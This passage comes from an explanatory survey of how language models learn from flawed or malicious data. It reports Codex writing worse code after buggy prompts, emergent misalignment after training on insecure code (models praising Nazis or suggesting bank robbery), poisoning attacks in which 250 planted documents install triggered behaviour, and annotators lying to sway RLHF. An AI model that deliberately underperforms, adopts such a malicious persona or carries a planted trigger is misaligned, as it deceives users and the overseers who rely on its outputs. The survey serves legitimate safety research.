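The smallest model barely learned the task and guessed. With ordinary fine-tuning, the largest did much worse than guessing. It would have scored 22% if it had learned the task from correct labels and always given the opposite answer, so it seems to have learned which answers were right and avoided them. Its greater ability made it better at copying the annotators' mistakes. REALM avoided this because the pool included one good annotator and the formula could ignore the other two. If all three had been wrong in the same way, REALM would have had no good annotator to rely on.

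One response is to rely less on annotators. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), Wen and other colleagues let a language model label examples itself. Their method searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can easily predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On tests of truthfulness and of checking solutions to mathematics problems, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. For judging which answers are more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on crowd workers' labels.

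The method replaces agreement between people with consistency within a model, so it shares the weakness of Weiss and Shanteau's index. If a model has a consistent misconception, the method will find labels that fit it. The researchers also report that the method can't recover a preference that the model has no prior concept of, such as one person's arbitrary taste in poems. A developer could use it to find out how the model already interprets "offensive", but it couldn't take into account the judgements of the three annotators in the earlier example.

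## Flawed code: does the model infer a careless author or a malicious one?

Before annotators judge its answers, a language model learns to predict how texts by millions of authors continue. The author's skill is rarely stated, so the model, like Karvonen's chess model, predicts better if it can estimate that skill from the text so far. This ability becomes a problem when someone gives the model poor work and wants a good continuation.

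### Why bugs lead to more bugs

Suppose that 90% of program files come from careful programmers, who put a bug in 5% of their functions, and 10% come from careless ones, who put a bug in half of theirs. With no other information, the chance of a bug in a file's first function is 9.5%. If the first three functions all have bugs, the odds are 111 to 1 that the author is careless, and the chance of a bug in the fourth rises to about 50%. If the first three are correct, that chance falls to about 6%.

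A model that predicted a bug 9.5% of the time in every file would do worse in both cases. So training teaches the model to follow buggy code with more buggy code, even if it could write the function correctly.

### The Codex experiment

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested this on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They used 158 short Python tasks, each with a description and a set of automatic tests. For 30 of the tasks they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one count, which usually lets the program run but makes it give wrong answers.

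Codex then attempted all 158 tasks under three conditions: after three other tasks with correct solutions, after three other tasks with buggy solutions, and with no examples in the prompt. It wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with three correct ones.

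*Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after a buggy prompt. Their advantage was even greater after a correct prompt, so the gap in performance between the two kinds of prompt widened with model size. A likely reason is that small models can't detect subtle bugs, so the bugs barely affect their predictions.

Chen and colleagues interpret the result as misalignment, not incompetence. They call a model misaligned if it gives a worse answer than the user wants, even though it could give the better one and could tell that the user wants it. Codex's results with correct examples showed that it could write better code. The researchers didn't test whether it could tell what the user wanted, but assumed that a little extra training would teach it to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

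They also considered whether the buggy examples confused the model simply because they were unusual. They thought this was unlikely to explain much, because Codex had learned from public code that contains many such bugs.

This experiment tested models that are now outdated. The largest Codex model solved only 28.8% of the full set of 164 tasks at the first attempt, and its developers had trained it only to predict text. Developers now also reward models for answers that pass automatic checks, which should favour correct code whatever the prompt contains. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 completed a program by repeating a bug that the program's own programmers had once made and later fixed. But GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and repeating a known bug isn't the same as writing worse code because the prompt is poor. It is unclear how much a buggy prompt harms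 the code that the models of 2026 write. Researchers have learned more about newer models by putting flawed code in the training data rather than the prompt.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

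In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how common the behaviour was, because the researchers had hand-picked the eight.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but to users who had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code points to malice when nobody asked for it, but that a request for teaching material explains it without any bad intent.

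But flawed code might also suggest carelessness. Suppose a careless programmer leaves a security hole in 30% of programs and a saboteur in 95%, and there is one saboteur for every thousand careless programmers. After three insecure programs in a row, the number of buggy examples Codex was given, the author is still about 30 times as likely to be careless. After ten, the author is about 100 times as likely to be a saboteur, because a careless programmer would probably have written some secure code by then. If the user had asked for insecure code, an honest programmer would supply it as reliably as a saboteur, so the code would not be evidence of the author's intent.

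Training adjusts a network in small steps and doesn't necessarily follow this arithmetic. But if it does something similar, mixing in secure code should reduce the misalignment, since the author would look more like someone who makes occasional mistakes. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that GPT-4o became even mildly misaligned only when 75% of the code in the dataset was insecure. This is weak support, because diluting bad data would weaken its effect under almost any explanation.

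### Wrong advice and odd tastes

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one (such as telling someone never to see a doctor) and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on the correct answers stayed aligned, while those trained on either kind of wrong answer became more misaligned than the ones trained on insecure code. One model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

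Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. This doesn't show that mistakes alone are enough to cause misalignment, because the data fit a malicious author better than an ignorant one. An honest but ignorant adviser would make subtle errors, but would also be right some of the time. Somebody who gets all 6,000 answers wrong must know the right ones, like an annotator who always picks the wrong label.

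Training on writing by real people, with their ordinary rate of mistakes, would be a fairer test of carelessness. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on some harmless human datasets, and after 5 to 10 training steps it became mildly misaligned. It also became slightly incoherent, so the result doesn't show whether it was imitating careless people or getting worse at answering.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were neither careless nor malicious but expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also caused some emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. They suggest that the model nevertheless treats the unpopular answers as signs of malice. If so, it misreads an unusual goal, as the robot does when it "corrects" the packing worker.

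### Villains and sarcasm inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder* to look for evidence of what GPT-4o had learned. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. They compared 2.1 million features before and after training on bad answers, and selected the 1,000 that had become most active. They then strengthened or weakened these features to see which ones changed the model's behaviour.

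The most influential feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Several of the other top features respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for the text behind the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

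These experiments support the idea that training on bad answers strengthens a type of character that the model had already learned from its pretraining data. They don't show that the model ruled out carelessness, because Wang and colleagues kept only the features that made the model misaligned. A feature for honest incompetence would probably have been excluded.

Nadaf's experiment suggests that carelessness and malice may be hard to separate. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity defined a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated fields. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So a contrast between reckless and careful speakers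 was enough to produce broad misalignment, although "dangerously reckless" already suggests more than a lack of skill.

Blocking the directions during training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to none, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. All of Nadaf's results come from one model.

Models also describe themselves differently after such training. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), misaligned models rated themselves at 0.53 on average on scales such as good to evil, while the original models were near zero. Further training to restore alignment lowered this to 0.19. But we can't tell from these ratings whether the models inferred anything about who wrote their training data, because a model that has learned to talk like a villain would call itself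 evil either way.

### Explanations that need no author

One alternative is that the model forgets its safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes narrow training as eroding safety alignment. As evidence of forgetting, *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) mentions that training on harmless data also causes some misalignment, though much less. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got about as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

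Another possible explanation is that the broad change is a by-product of learning to write insecure code, because the same parts of the network also produce unrelated answers. Nadaf tested this by comparing the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code requested for teaching. The step on unrequested insecure code favoured misaligned answers more strongly for 69% of the test prompts. This supports the idea that intent matters, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift towards misaligned answers that both datasets produced.

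By the end of training, the difference had disappeared from the models' actual answers. Models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. So an innocent reason for the insecure code didn't protect this smaller model against misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the new behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data. They used the model's internal activity before training to measure how similar each of 822 test questions was to the training data. After training, questions further from the training data drew less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they told an ordinary model to act evil, distance made almost no difference on average.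 They conclude that the trained models haven't simply adopted a general evil character.

The form of the data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same, the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. A saboteur's intent should be equally clear in either form, so this counts against the idea that the model is only inferring intent. But distance explains where the bad behaviour appears better than it explains why the behaviour is malicious, and it doesn't easily explain why the teaching version left GPT-4o harmless on ordinary questions.

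Dubiński and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1 make the teaching control less convincing. The model trained on the teaching version gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, even though they stated in the request that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%.

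If GPT-4.1 had simply concluded that it was helping a teacher, a teacher's request should be the least likely to make it malicious. It seems to have learned a bad character together with the circumstances in which that character appears. Inference of intent is therefore at best part of the explanation. It accounts for the original control and fits the features for villains, but it doesn't account for the effects of format and context.

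### Labelling good and bad data

If poor writing leads a model to predict more poor writing, developers can label the quality of each text so the model doesn't have to infer it. Chen and colleagues proposed labelling code by quality during training, then giving the model the "high quality" label whenever it writes for a user. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites 2023 work by Korbak and colleagues that added tags for good and bad to pretraining documents. Tan and colleagues report that adding such descriptions can improve the trained model's alignment. The ratings in Maia-2's training data served the same purpose for chess.

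Even a few labelling errors can make a "high quality" label fail when a user's own code is full of bugs, which is when the label is most needed. In the earlier example of careful and careless programmers, a perfectly accurate label would keep the chance of another bug at 5%, even after three buggy functions. Now suppose that 2% of the careless programmers' files have the label by mistake. A labelled file with three buggy functions in a row is then more likely to be one of these than the work of a careful programmer with bad luck, and the chance of another bug rises to 36%.

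Grading the data is also a large part of the work. Chen and colleagues note that most people find it very hard to write code without bugs, and they suggest using formal analysis or other automatic measures to select good examples. A model trained on labelled code still learns to write bad code, so anyone who can change the label can ask for it. Removing the bad code from the training data would avoid this, but the model would lose whatever else it could have learned from those files.

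### Training prompts that explain the flaw

*Inoculation prompting* uses a prompt to explain the flaw instead of grading it. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it when they used the model. This greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, cheating on tasks or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, and those trained on insecure code wrote it even without the prompt.

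A prompt that gave a harmless explanation for the bad code, rather than a malicious one, also reduced misalignment. It stated that the assistant's code often has a subtle error but that the assistant is otherwise helpful and honest. A similar prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. This fits the idea that the model needs some reason for the bad code and that a harmless reason is enough.

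*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version of this idea. Let p₀ be the probability of a flawed answer under an ordinary prompt, p₁ its probability under the prompt that explains the flaw, and q the probability that training aims for. The pressure to change the model is then proportional to

ln(q / p₁) = ln(q / p₀) − ln(p₁ / p₀)

Suppose q is close to 1 and the prompt raises the probability of the flawed answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The pressure falls from 6.9 to 2.3, because the prompt already accounts for most of the behaviour. Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), recommend choosing a prompt on the same principle. The developer tries several prompts on the model before training and uses the one that most strongly produces the flaw. For programs that cheat on their tests, the prompt might tell the model to write code that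 works only on the given test case.

The main drawback is that the bad behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The model later gave misaligned answers when a prompt merely told it to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on ordinary models.

In another of their experiments, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the same format as those answers. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten models. But when the researchers used the prompt again after training, the models gave that name almost every time. They often did so even when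 told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different training prompt worked much better, and the behaviour returned only with prompts very similar to it.

Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem in some cases. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly when a prompt asked it to. When they used this prompt with unrelated questions, 12% of the answers were misaligned if the model had been trained on its own wrong answers, and 22% if it had been trained on another model's. Similar or opposite prompts no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers. This didn't help much with Qwen3-32B.

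*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) keeps the explanatory prompt for the flawed data and adds clean examples under varied prompts, including some that ask for the opposite of the flaw. This is meant to narrow the range of prompts that bring the flaw back while preserving the behaviour the developer wants. Unlike the original method, it requires clean examples. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* also cites a finding that part of the benefit comes from using any fixed prompt in training, whatever it says. If so, the model may partly be learning to misbehave only when it sees the prompt, without inferring why. The paper also cites evidence that the method gives only partial protection when a model learns to cheat for rewards.

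Other ways of cleaning up a model have a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment on their test questions by training GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code. But Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment remained even after training on 10,000 examples of harmless conversation. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of code, 0.41% were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that request. Mixing harmless conversations into the training data hid more misalignment. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o seemed aligned on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for them in the form of code.

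A developer who tests only with ordinary questions would therefore approve a model that misbehaves whenever its users are programming. To find the problem, the developer has to know roughly what was wrong with the training data, which is harder if someone has planted documents in it to corrupt the model.

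## Demonstrators who mislead on purpose

An *adversarial demonstrator* supplies behaviour or labels intended to make a learner worse or harmful. Examples are someone who plants documents in training data and the packing worker who packs badly to keep her job. Most of the methods so far treat mistakes as accidents. Unlike accidents, deliberate harm does not happen at scattered moments and is not more common among unskilled people.

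### Why a saboteur can look skilled

Suppose the packing worker wastes the same two moves on every tray. A learner that infers her goal and her skill together will rate her as an expert at wasting moves, because she does it reliably. If the learner is given her intended goal, which is to use few moves, and can't represent negative skill, it will rate her as a guesser and ignore her. That is fairly safe, but a person who does nearly everything well and misleads on the rest is more dangerous.

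Suppose honest annotators are right 90% of the time. A saboteur knows more than they do and is right 98% of the time when she tries, but she tries to give the wrong answer to every question about one medicine. If those are 5% of the questions, her overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2%

A method that gives each person a single expertise level will rate her above the honest annotators. In the one-coin model, her vote has a weight of 2.62 and theirs 2.20. If two such saboteurs disagree with two honest annotators about the medicine, the model puts the odds at 2.3 to 1 in favour of the lie.

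Estimating accuracy separately for each topic would expose the saboteurs, as long as they were a minority on that topic. It would also penalise the three annotators who objected to comments about their own group, because they too disagree with everyone else on only one subject.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators can increase the share who mislead on purpose, because someone who lies according to a plan answers consistently and passes the filter. If 20 annotators in 100 are consistent liars and the filter removes 30 careless but honest people, the liars' share rises from 20% to 29%. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators answer without holding any real opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They weren't studying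 saboteurs, but the size of the effect shows how much the verdicts depend on who passes the filter.

A saboteur can also behave well until people trust her. If she answers 1,000 questions with 98% accuracy and then starts to lie, she can tell 88 lies before her average falls below 90%. Counting only her last 100 answers would cut this to eight, but an honest person's score over so few answers also varies by several points by chance. Until her first lie, her record is identical to that of an equally able honest person, so no method could use their answers to tell them apart.

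### The mirror problem

When liars outnumber honest annotators, a learner may mistake one group for the other. Suppose each question has two possible answers, A and B, and annotator m is right with probability p_m. If A is the answer to a share π of the questions, the probability of a particular set of labels on one question is

π × Π(A) p_m × Π(B) (1 − p_m) + (1 − π) × Π(A) (1 − p_m) × Π(B) p_m

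Here Π(A) is the product over the annotators who chose A, and Π(B) is the product over those who chose B. The first term covers the case where the answer is A, and the second the case where it is B. If we swap every true answer, which turns π into 1 − π, and replace every p_m by 1 − p_m, the two terms change places and their sum stays the same. This holds for every question, so we cannot distinguish the true answers from the swapped ones, however many labels we collect.

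Suppose two honest annotators are each right 90% of the time, and three others have agreed to lie and are each right 10% of the time. The labels fit equally well with the reverse explanation, in which the three liars are each right 90% of the time and the two honest annotators 10%. Dawid and Skene's method usually starts from the majority vote, which is wrong on 78% of these questions, so it will tend to rate the liars as the experts.

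A learner can break the tie by assuming that most people do better than chance. If it considers each annotator 90% likely to be honest, it favours a version with three honest people over one with two by 9 to 1. Here three of the five are lying, so this assumption leads the learner to trust the liars. It would have led to the truth if only two were lying.

Verified answers work whether honest annotators or liars are in the majority. Suppose that on one question the two honest annotators say A, the three liars say B, and the developer establishes that the answer is A. That verified answer favours the true version by 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1, which outweighs the 9 to 1 odds against it. Annotators don't always answer in their usual way, but a single verified answer would still point to the right version 99% of the time. Pan and colleagues likewise had an expert check five labels to find out which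 of their simulated demonstrators were skilled. After identifying the liars, the learner can reverse their labels and use them as evidence.

The PIQA simulation by Ghiasvand and colleagues, in which two of the three annotators were wrong 90% of the time, comes close to this case. When all three labelled every question, a model trained on the answers inferred by Dawid and Skene's method scored 35.1%. The same model would have scored about 68% with correct labels. Reversing all of those answers would give about 32%, so the model trained on the inferred answers had learned nearly the opposite of what correct labels would have taught it.

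REALM scored 64.8% on the same labels, but its success depended on how fast it was set to update its expertise estimates. In a related test with one label per question, it scored 66% with a fast setting and between 39% and 42% with three slower ones. A developer without correct answers to test against wouldn't know which setting had worked.

With more than two possible answers, liars have to agree on a wrong answer to look like a consensus. Ghiasvand and colleagues used PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with three options, to compare errors split evenly between the two wrong options with errors that fell on one of them 80% of the time. Concentrating the errors lowered the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning by a further 4 to 8 percentage points, depending on model size. REALM's accuracy changed by less than 2 points.

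### A few hundred documents

A model's pretraining data comes from a huge number of authors, most of whom nobody has vetted. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a few malicious documents in such data can affect a model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model write nonsense under one specific condition.

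At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier studies assumed an attacker would need a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

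A likely reason is that the clean text contains nothing about the condition in question. The planted documents are a tiny minority of the data, but they are the only ones that cover it, and they all demonstrate the same response. Adding more clean text on other subjects doesn't change this. Rating authors by their average quality wouldn't help either, since the planted documents may be the only ones their authors contributed.

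Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of bad examples mattered much more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the effect, but they didn't test whether it would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report that harm survived clean later training when 0.1% of the pretraining text was malicious. Their model with 4 billion parameters misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% or 92.7% of the test prompts, depending on the variant, and smaller models did so less often. Leading commercial models are much larger than the models in either study, so applying these results to them is an extrapolation.

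### Corrupted preference labels

Souly and colleagues also list several studies that found it feasible to attack RLHF by corrupting its preference labels. Most report only the share of labels corrupted, so we can't tell whether a fixed number of corrupted labels would also be enough. A simple calculation shows why the share alone is a poor guide.

Suppose honest annotators choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, while liars always choose the worse one. If liars supply 10% of the comparisons, the better answer still wins 72% of them. The reward model underestimates the difference between the two answers but ranks them correctly. The ranking reverses only when liars supply more than 37.5% of the comparisons, because 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5.

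But liars can concentrate on one subject. If questions about a medicine make up 5% of all comparisons, the liars need only 37.5% of those, which is 1.9% of the total. The reward model would still look accurate on a test that covered all subjects equally.

### Annotators who lie to get their way

An annotator may lie to make the model suit her, without wishing to harm it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ordinary RLHF gives annotators a reason to do this. When a developer pools comparisons from people with different preferences, the reward model in effect ranks answers by a *Borda count*, which scores each answer by how many comparisons it wins.

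Suppose five annotators compare answers A, B and C in pairs. Three think A is best, then B, then C. The other two think B is best, then A, then C. If everyone is honest, A wins 8 comparisons and B wins 7. But the two who like B best can make it come first by pretending to prefer C to A, even though everyone thinks C is the worst answer. A then wins only 6 comparisons, and B still wins 7.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a developer can prevent this. A rule for combining feedback is *strategyproof* if no annotator can get a result they prefer by lying, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, and that the developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across annotators.

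A simplified version of one of their examples has two features, detail and warmth, and two possible answers. Priya cares only about detail and Karl only about warmth.

| | Detail | Warmth | Total if both are honest | Total if Priya claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Second answer | ¾ | 0 | ¾ | ¾ |

If both are honest, the first answer wins and each of them gets ½. If Priya claims to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the second answer wins, so she gets ¾ and Karl gets nothing.

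A single dishonest annotator can do far more damage when there are more annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one existing method, one such annotator can reduce the average reward from nearly the highest possible to almost zero. She claims to care strongly about a feature that no annotator, herself included, cares about. Because the honest annotators give that feature no weight, her claim alone decides how the model treats it.

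Under a strategyproof rule, no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences, but in the worst case no such rule can achieve more than 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of annotators. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, by which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Suppose each of ten annotators has a favourite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. Following one annotator yields an average reward of 0.1, while the compromise yields 0.99. But a rule that chose the compromise would give annotators a reason to exaggerate how much they disliked it.

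### The median rule and its cost

The theorem allows for better rules if the developer can restrict the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding detail without losing warmth. (Priya and Karl's two answers didn't allow this.) Their rule then has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's feature weights separately from that person's comparisons.
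2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, and collect all the medians that the plausible ranges allow.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of those medians.

Suppose five annotators give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Both the mean and the median are 0.4. If the first annotator reports −10 instead of 0.2, the median stays at 0.4 but the mean falls to −1.64, and a model that uses the mean starts to avoid something that all five people like.

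When features are independent, the best policy increases every feature with a positive weight and reduces every feature with a negative weight as far as it can. So only the sign of each feature's median weight matters, and with an odd number of annotators, that is the sign most of them reported. The rule is therefore a majority vote on each feature, and exaggerating doesn't give anyone more influence.

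However, the rule also ignores honest differences in how much people care. If three annotators slightly like a feature, with weights of 0.1, and two strongly dislike it, with weights of −1, the mean is −0.34 and the median is 0.1. The model therefore increases the feature, although this makes people worse off on average.

Estimation errors add to the cost. If everyone reports honestly, Kleine Buening and colleagues' bound on how far the average reward falls below the best possible is

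shortfall ≤ C × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × coverage

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per annotator, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and C stands for unspecified constants. Coverage is larger when the comparisons reveal little about the best policy. The first term comes from using the median instead of the mean, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second comes from estimating each person's weights separately, and it grows with the number of people. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make roughly four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. This is true even when all the annotators want the same thing.

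The first term shrinks only if the median approaches the mean as more annotators join. In a large population with the same split as in the example, three fifths slightly in favour and two fifths strongly against, the median would never approach the mean. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a minority with strong preferences.

Estimation errors also make the rule only approximately strategyproof. An annotator might still gain a little by lying, but the most she can gain roughly halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples.

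Whether using the median encourages honest reports depends on what annotators want. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators care about how the final model behaves. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) instead analyses annotators who give feedback repeatedly and each want the system to adopt their own report. This gives them a reason to guess the median and report it. In equilibrium everybody reports the same number, which may be unrelated to what any of them prefers, and the total loss can grow in proportion to time.

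### Votes, lotteries and payments

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside how to estimate preferences and ask which rules for turning reported preferences into model behaviour are strategyproof. They show that a rule is strategyproof exactly when each person in effect chooses from a menu of model behaviours that depends only on what the others reported. Nobody can change their own menu, so each person does best by reporting honestly and receiving their favourite item on it.

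Two kinds of rule have this property. One takes a vote on each question the model will have to decide, counting which answer each person prefers but not how strongly. It is close to the median rule, with questions in place of features. The other is *random dictatorship*, which picks one annotator at random and gives the model that person's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can reproduce the rule's average effect, so nobody has to draw an annotator at random.

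Majority vote and random dictatorship respond differently to liars. If the honest annotators agree and make no errors, liars have no effect on a majority vote while they number less than half, but the vote fails completely once they exceed half. Under random dictatorship, 10 liars among 100 annotators control the outcome 10% of the time, which may be acceptable for the tone of an answer but not for the dose of a medicine.

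Developers can also pay people to be honest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes for questions whose answers nobody can check. In the simplest kind, two annotators are paid when their answers match. This encourages careful work if people answer independently, but it rewards collusion. If three of five annotators always lie and the other two are always right, each liar matches two others and each honest annotator matches only one, so each liar earns twice as much. Payments also have little effect on someone who lies for reasons other than money.

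### How many dishonest people each defence tolerates

The table compares the defences for a question with two possible answers, assuming that the liars always give the wrong one.

| Defence | Share of dishonest people it tolerates | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging how strongly people feel | None, if they can report any number | Honesty |
| Majority vote or median | Under 50% if honest people never err, under 37.5% if they are right 80% of the time | An honest majority on every subject |
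| Random dictatorship | Any, but harm grows with the share | Tolerance for some bad outcomes |
| A cap on each source | None by itself | A way to tell sources apart |
| Verified answers | Any | Known answers, and liars who can't recognise the checks |

Capping how much each source may contribute stops one dishonest person from dominating the data by supplying many labels. If nobody may supply more than 1% of the labels, it takes at least 38 people to exceed the 37.5% threshold, though one person with 38 accounts could do the same. A cap on each source's share of the whole dataset also doesn't stop planted documents. A cap of 0.01% per source would be about 60 times too loose to stop the 250 planted documents in the largest models' data. To stop them, the cap would have to apply within each narrow subject.

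The median and the majority vote can both fail when liars concentrate on one subject, because an honest majority overall doesn't guarantee an honest majority on that subject. Both methods work best when many people answer the same question, which is expensive.

Checking people's answers against verified ones tolerates a larger share of liars than any other method. Coyne notes that developers may check annotators either against one another or against answers the developers have settled themselves, and often don't explain their choice. Only the second check works when most annotators are lying. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a cheaper method for unvetted users, which uses known differences in performance between models to filter and weight users' preferences. If a user often prefers the weaker model's answers, their preferences would get less weight, although some of these users may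 just have different tastes.

How well verified answers expose sabotage depends on which questions the developer checks. Suppose annotators must get at least 15 of 20 questions with known answers right to pass. An honest annotator who is right 90% of the time passes 98.9% of the time, and someone who lies about everything almost never passes. The saboteur who lies only about one medicine passes 99.8% of the time, slightly more often than the honest annotator. Two wrong answers about the medicine would favour sabotage over honest error by 96 to 1, but a developer who chooses checks at random needs about 40 of them to include two on that subject. If the saboteur can recognise the checks, she will answer them honestly, and adding more won't expose her.

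The developer also needs someone to supply the verified answers, and a reason to trust that person. Agreement with the other annotators can't establish the person's honesty, because those annotators are themselves under suspicion.

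## Guarantees for imitating a trusted person

If a developer trains a system to act exactly as an honest and capable person does, we might expect the system to be about as safe as that person. Some researchers have argued this for the risk of human extinction, and others have proved theorems about any event that the person would be unlikely to cause.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a highly advanced imitator of people would probably not wipe out humanity. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would be a very poor imitation of any person, and an advanced imitator should imitate people well. Developers train long-term planning agents, by contrast, to be as competent as possible, and Cohen and Hutter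 want regulators to treat these agents differently from imitators.

The argument concerns only extinction, so an imitator could be safe in this sense and still cause the ordinary harms that people cause. Cohen and Hutter answer six objections to the argument, three of which depend on how skilled the imitator is at planning.

### Could the copy plan better than the person?

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations should predict their decisions by roughly reproducing their planning. But the reproduction is unlikely to be exact. A person may plan only a certain distance ahead, or stop caring about more of something once she has enough, and the learner might infer a version of her planner without these limits.

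For example, the packing worker wants full trays, so she packs until her shift ends. A planner with the same goal and no limits might try to guarantee full trays forever, which would be easier if it controlled the warehouse and everyone who could interfere. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the learner would have the right reward function but the wrong planner.

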